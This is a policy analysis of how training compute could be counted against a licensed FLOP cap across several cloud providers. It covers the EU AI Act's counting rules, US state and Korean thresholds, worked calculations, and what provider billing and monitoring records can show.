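# Metering Training Compute Against a Licensed Cap Across Several Cloud Providers

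## What a metered compute licence would have to count

A metered compute licence would be a permit to train an AI model using no more than an amount of computation set in advance, with a running count of how much the holder has used. No country or international body issues such a licence today, but several governments write amounts of computation into their AI laws. Developers of large models often rent their hardware from cloud companies. If a developer rents from three companies in three countries, each company knows only its own part of the total. Anyone enforcing a limit would have to express all three parts in the same unit and count them against a single cap.

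The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication. "Compute" means the number of FLOPs a job takes from start to finish.

### Why governments count training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly the model predicted each one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations in this process, and estimate that it has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

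Regulators are interested in training compute because it roughly predicts what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the size of a model's prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. It rises with cost, so rules based on it fall mostly on rich companies. Heim and Koessler point out that an outsider, such as a cloud company, can check it without learning the developer's secrets.

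In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare compute with the other inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that only a few firms make. Large training runs need thousands of them, and their owners can refuse access. The paper considers several policies, including compulsory reports of training compute from cloud providers and an international registry of AI chips.

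Compute is still a crude proxy for danger. A specialised model trained with little compute can do harm, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute used as a first filter, and tests of the model itself used to decide what safeguards it needs. Their argument supports a reporting rule better than a hard limit, since a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year.

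### How developers use rented accelerators

An accelerator is a chip built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. A compute provider installs these chips in its data centres, supplies power, cooling and networking, and rents them out by the hour or under contracts that can run for years. The customer loads its own software and data. During training, the customer's program spreads the work over thousands of chips. Each chip handles a share of the data or a piece of the model, and the chips constantly exchange results so that they all work on the same set of parameters.

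Cloud providers usually measure compute in accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator made available to a customer for one hour, whether or not it is busy. A provider must know this figure to bill the customer, but it does not need to know whether the chips were training a model, answering users' questions or waiting for data. Its other records may give clues about how the chips were used.

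### Thresholds, caps and capacity limits

A threshold is an amount of compute above which a duty begins. The developer may go past it, provided that it then files the reports or runs the tests that the law requires. All the compute laws now on the books take this form:

- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.
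- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, places safety and disclosure duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train.
- New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act also uses 10^26 and takes effect on the same day as New York's, with compulsory outside audits of the largest developers from 2028.
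- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets 10^26 FLOP as one of three conditions for its rules on the most advanced systems.

The European threshold survived a revision. In November 2025 the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the Commission's proposed amendments failed to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to the legal information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force. The three American states have converged on one template, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a de facto national standard. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a 10^26 reporting threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when Morrison Foerster's *States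 Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) appeared in September. In South Korea a system must also be state of the art and capable of wide and serious effects on life, safety or rights. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* adds that the ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year.

A licensed cap is the largest amount of compute that a licence lets its holder use. Once the holder reaches it, the work has to stop, whatever reports the developer files. Somebody therefore has to keep a count during the run that stays accurate until the last operation. A threshold requires less precision, because the exact total stops mattering once everyone agrees that a model is over the line. The American state laws even cover a developer who has only begun a run and intends to pass 10^26, according to the definitions in KPMG's *State AI Safety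 Laws* (2026).

A capacity limit restricts how much hardware someone holds or can access, but not how long the hardware runs. Executive Order 14110 had a rule of this type, which required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed. US export controls rate chips by total processing performance, which is also a measure of capacity. Sastry and colleagues use the phrase "compute caps" for physical limits on the connections between chips, which also restrict hardware without metering the work it does.

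Even specialists can easily confuse a total number of operations with a speed. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", but the statute's threshold is a cumulative total. A machine running at that speed would need a hundred billion of today's better chips.

### How close existing proposals come

The scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows from how US regulators approve aircraft designs, is probably the closest thing to a training licence in the policy literature. A developer would need a regulator's authorisation before starting a training run above a large compute threshold, and the application would specify the model, a timeline and the expected growth in its abilities. *Certified Safe* also calls for better tracking of compute use, which the regulator would need to catch developers who didn't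 apply.

More recent proposals limit other quantities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the compute used by every workload, in GPU-hours (accelerator-hours for one kind of chip), and then shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, that research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. This limits only the share, so a company that doubled its hardware could double the research and still comply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for voluntary limits based on pretraining loss, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A loss limit tracks the model's quality more closely than a FLOP count does, but it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows.

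Researchers have drafted treaties with hard compute limits, but no state has adopted one. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report commissioned by California's governor that recommends giving the state power to "cap" recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that trains its own more powerful successors. In November 2026 the recommendation was awaiting legislation. Internationally, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU is still seeking an agreement on AI security over American resistance, and that Finland and Norway lead an initiative, with 20 other signatories, for a body to monitor AI safety.

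### Two ways to calculate compute

The first formula starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time

Peak throughput is the most operations per second that a chip can perform at a given number format. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the work achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. This assumes full utilisation. At 40%, the chip would perform about 7.5×10^19 FLOP in the same time.

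The second formula starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the program multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the program works out how to correct the error, which takes two such multiply-and-add pairs per parameter, or 4 more operations. One pair finds how the parameter should change, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would therefore need about 10^26 FLOP.

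The second formula is an approximation for standard pretraining. It omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The formula also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model generates many practice answers, and generating each token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter.

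One formula uses chips and hours, which the provider knows, and the other uses parameters and tokens, which the developer knows. A regulator with both sets of figures could work out the utilisation they imply and ask questions if it looked odd. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for counting compute, but thought the details were not critical because compute was growing fourfold a year. That seems right for a threshold. A cap doesn't need extreme precision either, but a 10% error on a 10^26 FLOP licence is 10^25 FLOP, as much as the EU's entire threshold.

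### A licence shared among three providers

Suppose that a developer holds a licence for 10^26 FLOP. It rents 20,000 accelerators from Provider A, 15,000 from Provider B and 5,000 from Provider C, each in a different jurisdiction. Every chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation. One accelerator-hour then yields

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44×10^18 FLOP,

and the cap equals 10^26 ÷ (1.44×10^18), or about 69 million accelerator-hours. The 40,000 chips together use 960,000 accelerator-hours a day, so they exhaust the licence in about 72 days.

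| Provider | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours per day | FLOP per day | FLOP when the cap runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 480,000 | 6.9×10^23 | 5.0×10^25 |
| B | 15,000 | 360,000 | 5.2×10^23 | 3.75×10^25 |
| C | 5,000 | 120,000 | 1.7×10^23 | 1.25×10^25 |
| All three | 40,000 | 960,000 | 1.38×10^24 | 10^26 |

On the day the licensed compute runs out, Provider A has supplied half the cap and Provider C an eighth. If each provider compared only its own figures with the full 10^26 FLOP, none would see a reason to stop, and the developer could eventually use three times the cap. A capacity limit of 40,000 chips would not help either, because those chips running for a full year would perform about 5×10^26 FLOP.

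The size of the cap is realistic for 2026. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. A commenter points out that the very largest models could have used more without contradicting the statement. backslashN worries that if so little compute is enough, dangerous training could soon be possible on hardware that nobody monitors. A meter on licensed providers would not detect such training.

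### From a rented chip to a debited balance

Metering the example takes four steps: tie usage to a licence, measure it, decide whether it counts, and debit one balance.

To tie usage to a licence, each provider has to know which licence its customer is working under. The developer might rent from Provider C through a subsidiary or a reseller, so that the invoice carries another company's name. If C's 5,000 chips were not counted against the licence, the recorded balance would reach zero after about 83 days instead of 72, and the developer would by then have used 1.14×10^26 FLOP.

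Measurement converts each provider's usage record into FLOP. Hours and chip models are fairly easy to establish, but utilisation is harder. A developer that declared 30% while achieving 40% would leave a quarter of its compute uncounted. A regulator could avoid disputes over utilisation by counting every chip as if it ran at peak, but the example licence would then run out after 29 days, with only 4×10^25 FLOP of actual work done. A fixed conversion rate per accelerator-hour lies between these options, but it would reward developers who get more out of each chip than the rate assumes.

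A metered licence would also have to specify which measured work counts. The same accelerators can train models and serve customers, and a training licence would presumably count only the training. Failed runs, small experiments and later fine-tuning are harder to classify. California counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, and the EU has its own counting rules. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Those ratios are from 2024, and several labs have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so counting only pretraining would now miss a larger share of the total.

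The debit needs a registry, a shared ledger that records the cap, the drawdown (the amount already charged) and the remaining balance. In one week the three providers supply 9.7×10^24 FLOP, nearly a tenth of the licence, so weekly reports could reveal an overrun only after it had happened. Near the end of the licence, even an up-to-date ledger can fail. If 10^24 FLOP remain and all three providers check the balance at the same moment before approving another day's work, each finds enough for its own chips, but together they overshoot the remaining balance by 38%. A registry could prevent this with reservations, setting aside part of the balance for each provider before the work starts and settling the difference afterwards. Reservations would give the developer less flexibility, because compute reserved at Provider A would be unavailable at Provider B until A had settled its account.

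## The EU AI Act: which computation counts towards a model

The European Union has defined what its compute threshold measures in more detail than any other lawmaker. Article 51 of the AI Act applies the 10^25 FLOP threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, includes in that total any work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it also lists exceptions, which cause most of the difficulties.

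The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

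The 2026 amendment to the Act seems to have left the counting rules unchanged. It dealt with missing technical standards and unfinished national governance, and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. At that date the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, so the 2025 guidelines are still the rules in use.

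### Estimating the total

A developer has to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the number to two significant figures and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the developer should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. This monitoring is the closest the EU rules come to metering, but only the developer tracks the compute.

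The count starts with the large pre-training run, and any later work by the same company belongs to the same model, even after release. A developer therefore can't reset the total by renaming an updated model. The Commission uses a narrower count to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, including only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. The guide figure for that count is 10^23 FLOP.

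Developers may use either of the two standard formulas. For the hardware-based estimate, they average the peak throughput of different chip types, weighted by the number of each, and add up separate periods if the number of chips changes. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips. With a peak of 3×10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is

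200,000 × 3,600 × 3×10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 10^23 FLOP.

The 50% utilisation figure is an assumption, and the Commission's other hardware example also uses it. If the true utilisation were 40%, the total would be a fifth lower.

Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format, but chips run faster with shorter numbers. In the forum thread that backslashN started, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov says that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers usually doubles the speed of older Nvidia chips. An accelerator-hour can then include twice as many countable operations, and no one can tell from the hours alone which format the customer chose.

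The architecture-based estimate is usually 6 × parameters × tokens. The Commission limits this shortcut to "large" dense models, meaning those with well over a twelfth as many parameters as the number of tokens they take in at once. Every modern language model easily meets this condition. The condition in the scaling-law research is stricter because it compares the number of tokens with the model's width, which is how many numbers the model carries for each token. For a width of 16,000 and passages of 8,000 tokens, the shortcut omits about 4% of the computation. With passages of 128,000 tokens, the omitted computation could be as much as two-thirds of the formula's total. A developer that trains heavily on long documents could therefore follow the guidelines exactly and still report far too little compute.

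The Commission accepts any method if the developer's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. A 30% margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training starts, but a developer that reports 8×10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04×10^25 and still be within it.

The same tolerance would be far too loose for a cap. A developer that reported exactly 10^26 FLOP could have used 1.3×10^26, and the extra 3×10^25 is about 22 days of work for the 40,000 accelerators in the earlier licence example. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended that developers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, so that a large gap between them would prompt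 questions, but the Commission decided to require only one.

### A broad count and a narrow one

The Commission could have chosen either of two other sets of rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidance on measuring training compute in May 2024. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), the Forum would let the calculation vary with context, count only the end-to-end training of the model, and leave out recomputed operations and discarded branches of development. The paper proposes a stricter alternative that counts all the compute a developer uses on a project, including unsuccessful attempts and the training of helper models.

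They disagree mainly about how developers will behave. Casper and colleagues expect a company that wants to look small to move its work into whatever category is exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3. In their view, the Forum's exclusions would let companies hide large parts of a project. They also note that the Forum represents the industry.

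There is still a decent argument for a narrow count. If compute is a proxy for what a finished model can do, then counting operations that did not change the model itself only adds noise. A cautious laboratory that ran many small tests would appear to have built a more powerful model than a reckless laboratory that ran none.

Both sides accept approximations when exact figures are unavailable. Casper and colleagues want developers to justify each one in an itemised report that an auditor can check. They would also add a separate spending threshold, because a developer that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid but may not know how much compute went into them.

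They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission would count that training because it includes any compute that directly changes the model's parameters. It exempts purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, whether or not its purpose is safety.

### Failed runs and recomputed activations

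The EU rules do not count compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it. This exempts exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data. Casper and colleagues would count a developer's repeated attempts. If the developer trained several models and released the best, they would also count the compute used to train the others.

The Commission's reasoning about data supports the broader view. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the full set to find those 10. A developer that trains five models and picks one needed all five in much the same sense, but could probably classify the other four as research. Under a licence, five runs of 4.5×10^25 FLOP would total 2.25×10^26 if all of them counted, more than twice the cap in the earlier example, while the released model alone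 would use less than half the cap.

A narrower technical dispute is whether recomputation counts towards a model's total. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass uses. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recompute them later, which doesn't change the finished model.

Take a model with 5×10^11 parameters and 1.5×10^13 training tokens. The standard formula gives

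6 × 5×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 4.5×10^25 FLOP.

If the developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the chips perform 2 more operations per parameter for each token, and the total becomes

8 × 5×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 6×10^25 FLOP.

The Commission and the Forum would both accept the first figure. Casper and colleagues would use the second, because they count all the work the hardware carried out. Both totals are far above the EU threshold, so the choice doesn't affect whether the model meets it. Under a licence for 5×10^25 FLOP, however, the developer would have 10% of its allowance left by the first count and would have exceeded the cap by 20% by the second.

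Recomputation also complicates the comparison of the two formulas. With a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 31 million accelerator-hours, this run has a utilisation of 40% if recomputation is excluded and 53% if it is included. Engineers use both measures, so a regulator could suspect fraud when two honest reports differ by a third, unless the rules fixed one definition.

### Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning

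Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Under the EU rules, the compute used to generate it counts if the data is private, but not if it is publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell it apart from other data on the internet. A developer can therefore lower its total by publishing the data set before training on it. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free, open resources, but they suggest counting anything that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for instance in the previous six months. They would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that one partner could not use the exemption by releasing a half-finished model for another to complete.

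In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission exempts the compute that trained the teacher. The exemption doesn't mention running the teacher to produce material for the student, and the general rule would seem to cover that. The difference can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. If the 5×10^11-parameter model above teaches a student a tenth of its size, using 1.5×10^13 tokens, the possible totals are:

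| What the count includes | FLOP for the student | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.5×10^24 | A count of the final run alone |
| Also the teacher's forward passes | 1.95×10^25 | A plain reading of the EU annex |
| Also the teacher's training | 6.45×10^25 | Casper and colleagues |

The totals differ by a factor of 14, and only the first is below the EU threshold. Lawyers have found the rule confusing as well. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) counts the original model's compute towards a distilled version, which is hard to reconcile with the annex. This may be because a separate rule treats everything a developer does after its pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If so, a small model could have the same legal status as the developer's larger model even though the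 larger model's FLOP don't count towards it.

Licensing developers instead of models would avoid much of this problem. The registry would count the teacher's training against the developer's cap once, when it took place, and count the student's training later, so nobody would have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to attribute to the student. The problem would remain when the teacher belonged to another company.

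The annex has no entry for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer reinforces the successful attempts. The general rule covers it, since it improves the model and changes its parameters. By analogy with synthetic data, the compute used to generate attempts that the developer discards should count too. If the same large model writes 10^13 tokens of practice answers and the developer trains on the best tenth, writing the answers takes 10^25 FLOP and training on the selected ones takes 3×10^24. A developer that applied the standard formula only to the tokens it kept would report less than a quarter of the total.

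Reinforcement learning often needs auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the answers. The Commission exempts the compute used to train them, although they can greatly affect the result. It is less clear whether the compute used to run a reward model counts. The exemption covers only training, so a strict reader would include that compute.

### Fine-tuning by another company

Companies often take a finished model and train it further. The Commission did not want every such company to take on the duties of a model developer, so it set a guide figure under which a company becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The threshold is a fraction of the original compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. The company's duties cover only its modification,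 but if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to carry it too.

For the model in the worked example, a third of the original compute is 1.5×10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore add 1.4×10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for a new model, without becoming responsible for the result. If the company did not know the original total and could not estimate it, the limit would fall to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. Finding out how much compute the first developer used can therefore raise a company's limit more than fourfold.

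The rule also does not add successive modifications together. Three independent companies could each add 1.4×10^25 FLOP in turn, nearly doubling the compute behind the model, and none of them would reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet the criterion, and described it as mainly forward-looking. A compute licence would have to count each modifier's compute from the first operation, or developers could hand the last part of a training run to somebody else to stay under the cap.

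Sometimes it isn't obvious who did the fine-tuning, because many developers let customers upload data and adjust a model remotely without giving them the parameters. The Commission decides case by case, and control over the parameters may be an important factor. The cloud company's invoice might name the developer even though the customer ordered the fine-tuning.

### Whether the total tracks capability

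Counting compute carefully is worthwhile only if the total is a useful measure of what the regulator wants to control. Heim and Koessler argued that compute works as a first filter, to be followed by tests of the model. Erben, Negele and colleagues, whose study Heim co-wrote, say the filter should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models but needn't be perfect. Unlike a hard cap, the Act allows exceptions in both directions. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

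The filter has also become less reliable since legislators chose it. When they drafted the Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, and more of it consistently produced a better model. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training, which can use a lot of compute and often go uncounted. Caputo (2025) adds that pre-training needed so many chips and so much energy that regulators could see who was scaling up.

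The EU's broad general rule addresses part of Epoch AI's objection, because it counts private synthetic data and, on a fair reading, reinforcement learning. The exemptions for teacher models and reward models leave the rest unaddressed. Erben, Negele and colleagues point out that models can also improve after training by working longer on each question, a problem that better counting wouldn't solve. They also warn that every definition of cumulative compute encourages developers to design systems that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

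Anthropic stated on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year stayed below 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that these included some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir_Nesov had earlier put one generation of Claude Opus models at 3×10^26 operations, and after the announcement roughly halved the estimate of the hardware involved. If a well-informed outsider can be wrong by that much, outside estimates are little use for catching a developer that understates its total by 30%.

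Drawing on Anthropic's own numbers, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could, on its own, miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it can't see their figures, which the leading laboratories generally keep secret.

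David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticized the lower threshold a few days before. He argued that it would impose costs on smaller developers, and estimated that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic's statement is consistent with a few systems of that size, but it means 10^27 is a poor guide to what a frontier model needs.

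In 2025, Erben, Negele and colleagues had recommended the opposite change. They wanted the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would include older models that probably posed no systemic risk and give the regulator too many to assess. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. McCandlish and Erben's group can both be right that a high threshold misses dangerous models and a low one includes harmless ones, because efficient new models and inefficient old ones can use the same amount of compute.

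A cap would face the same problem with less room for correction. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 may have needed 3×10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods could produce an equally capable model with about 10^26. If that is right, a licence for 10^26 FLOP would have prevented the original run but would permit its equivalent today. Even if the registry counted every operation correctly, the regulator would still need to test the models to know how far to lower the cap.

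## What cloud billing and monitoring records show

EU law leaves the counting to the developer, but if the developer rents its chips, its cloud provider also has figures. The provider knows which machines the developer used and for how long, and may know how heavily they were used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers could learn from such records without reading their customers' code or data. It uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer has used on a particular cluster. Workload classification is the separate task of working out what kind of job the customer was running.

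A provider can total a customer's compute without knowing how much of it was training. If a customer used 3×10^25 FLOP on a cluster, no single training run there can have used more. That upper bound is enough to show that most customers are far below a reporting threshold. It is less favourable to a licence holder, because the registry would have to count everything the developer did on the cluster as training, including answering users' questions.

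### Estimates from the bill

The simplest estimate, which Heim and colleagues call the theoretical budget, needs only billing data. The provider applies the hardware formula to the accelerators it assigned to the customer and the time they were available, assuming a level of utilisation. Providers charge for on-demand machines by the second or the hour and for reserved machines by the day or the month, so they know the hours accurately. Egan and Heim had already proposed a threshold in total operations in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), because providers bill in chip-hours, which can be converted into operations.

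The conversion is less certain than the hours, as an example in *Governing Through the Cloud* shows. In a footnote, Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations. The footnote doesn't give the chip's peak. Nvidia rates the standard data-centre H100 at 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, and with that peak the total is

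60,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6×10^26 FLOP.

On these assumptions, the customer would pass 10^26 FLOP after 57 days, or could reach it in 90 days with 38,000 chips. The original figure would be right if the peak were about 630 trillion operations per second, or if utilisation were 22%. It was meant to show that very few customers could train a model of that size, and the discrepancy doesn't affect that conclusion. But the same discrepancy would put a developer licensed for 10^26 FLOP almost 60% over its cap. A usage record therefore has to state the peak and the number format behind any FLOP figure.

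### Measurements from the machines

A provider can also replace the assumed utilisation with measurements, which gives an empirical budget. The most direct source is the accelerator's performance counters, which count the instructions the chip executes. If the provider knows how many operations each instruction performs, it can calculate the FLOP. To read the counters, it may need the chip maker's software and privileged access to the machine. A customer that rents a bare machine and controls all the software on it could presumably refuse that access.

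Memory traffic is a less direct measure. A chip has to load data before it can calculate with them, so a provider can estimate the number of operations from the bytes loaded if it knows roughly how many operations the program performs on each byte. This ratio varies a lot between programs. In training, the chip uses each parameter it loads for thousands of tokens at once, but when a model is writing an answer for one user, the chip uses it for a single token. Memory traffic can therefore help distinguish training from answering users, but it gives a poor FLOP count when the provider doesn't know which one is running.

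Network traffic shows which machines are working together. The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so regular bursts of data among 10,000 accelerators suggest one large job. If two groups of machines can't communicate, they are probably not part of the same run. Traffic entering and leaving the cluster, which providers meter and sometimes bill, can show whether machines elsewhere took part. Power consumption can also help, since a busy accelerator draws much more power than an idle one, but power draw doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

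Heim and colleagues assessed which of these records providers already collected and whether customers could alter them:

| Record | Who holds it | Already collected in 2024? | Can the customer alter it? | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Provider or reseller | Yes | Often, by giving false details | Who ultimately controls the customer |
| Hardware assigned and hours | Provider | Yes | Hardly at all | How busy the chips were, and with what |
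| Network traffic and power | Provider | Yes | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed | An exact number of operations |
| Chip utilisation and memory traffic | Provider, if it has access to the machine | By some providers | Yes, with the same likely cost | Whether the work belonged to the licensed run |
| Code, data and training settings | Customer | No | Yes, unless secure hardware vouches for them | Work done at another provider |

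Heim and colleagues base their assessment on providers' published policies and on interviews, including six about monitoring between October 2023 and February 2024. These sources are decent evidence of what providers collected at the time, but weaker evidence of how well a determined customer could cheat, because the assessment included no attempts at evasion. The researchers also note that no major provider had published its exact procedures for measuring and billing use.

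Measured operations are an upper bound too, because some of them may not belong to the licensed run. The counters also include operations used to recompute activations, which the EU tells developers to leave out and which can add a third to the total.

### Who pays under each charging rule

Suppose that a training run executes 6×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A registry that charges for measured operations debits 6×10^25. If the registry instead charges every accelerator-hour at peak, it debits

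6×10^25 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5×10^26 FLOP.

Under a licence for 10^26 FLOP, a developer would finish this run with 40% of its allowance left if the registry charged for measured operations, but would have to stop two-thirds of the way through if it charged for peak throughput. The registry could also charge each hour at a fixed utilisation, such as 40%. The table compares three developers that perform the same 6×10^25 FLOP on H100s at different levels of efficiency.

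| Utilisation achieved | H100-hours used | Charge for measured FLOP | Charge for hours at 40% | Charge for hours at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67 million | 6×10^25 | 9.6×10^25 | 2.4×10^26 |
| 40% | 42 million | 6×10^25 | 6×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 |
| 55% | 31 million | 6×10^25 | 4.4×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 |

For the same training, both hourly rules count 2.2 times as much compute against the least efficient developer as against the most efficient one. The rules differ only in scale. A regulator could multiply the cap by 2.5, count each hour at peak, and get the same result as counting at 40%. Companies with less experienced engineers, companies using new chips with immature software, and anyone whose work keeps chips waiting would lose. Large laboratories with good engineers would gain, and they would have a reason to keep improving, since raising utilisation from 40% to 55% would let them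 do 38% more training on the same licence.

Debiting measured operations from the cap treats the three developers equally, but it relies on records that a customer can influence. A developer could reduce its debit by making the counters read low, but it can do very little to change the hours on its bill. Debiting billed hours at peak throughput also gives the regulator a firm upper limit on the operations performed, because no chip can exceed its peak.

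One compromise would be to count compute against the cap at the chips' peak rate by default, and to count less for developers that give the provider access to the counters. The developer would then have to prove that its chips ran below peak. An efficient company might not bother, but the company at 25% utilisation could cut its counted compute by three-quarters. Its provider would have to protect the counters from tampering, and someone would have to fund that work.

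### Idle chips and mixed work

Idle chips are the easiest case to measure, but hourly charging counts their idle time as training compute. Suppose that Provider A in the earlier licence example hands over its 20,000 accelerators ten days before the developer's software is ready. The chips sit idle for 4.8 million accelerator-hours. At the example's rate of 1.44×10^18 FLOP per hour, the registry would debit 6.9×10^24 FLOP, about 7% of the licence. A faulty network could use up just as much of the licence, even if the provider was to blame.

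Counters and power readings are far more reliable for showing that a chip was idle than for counting the operations it performed. A registry could therefore exempt idle hours without metering the rest. It would need to check claims of idleness, since a developer might want to use the hours it claims as exempt.

Training is harder to meter on chips that also serve users. If the developer in the example spent 30% of its accelerator-hours on inference (answering users' questions), its licence should last 103 days instead of 72. But if it misreported a tenth of its training as inference, it could perform 1.11×10^26 FLOP of training before the registry showed an empty balance.

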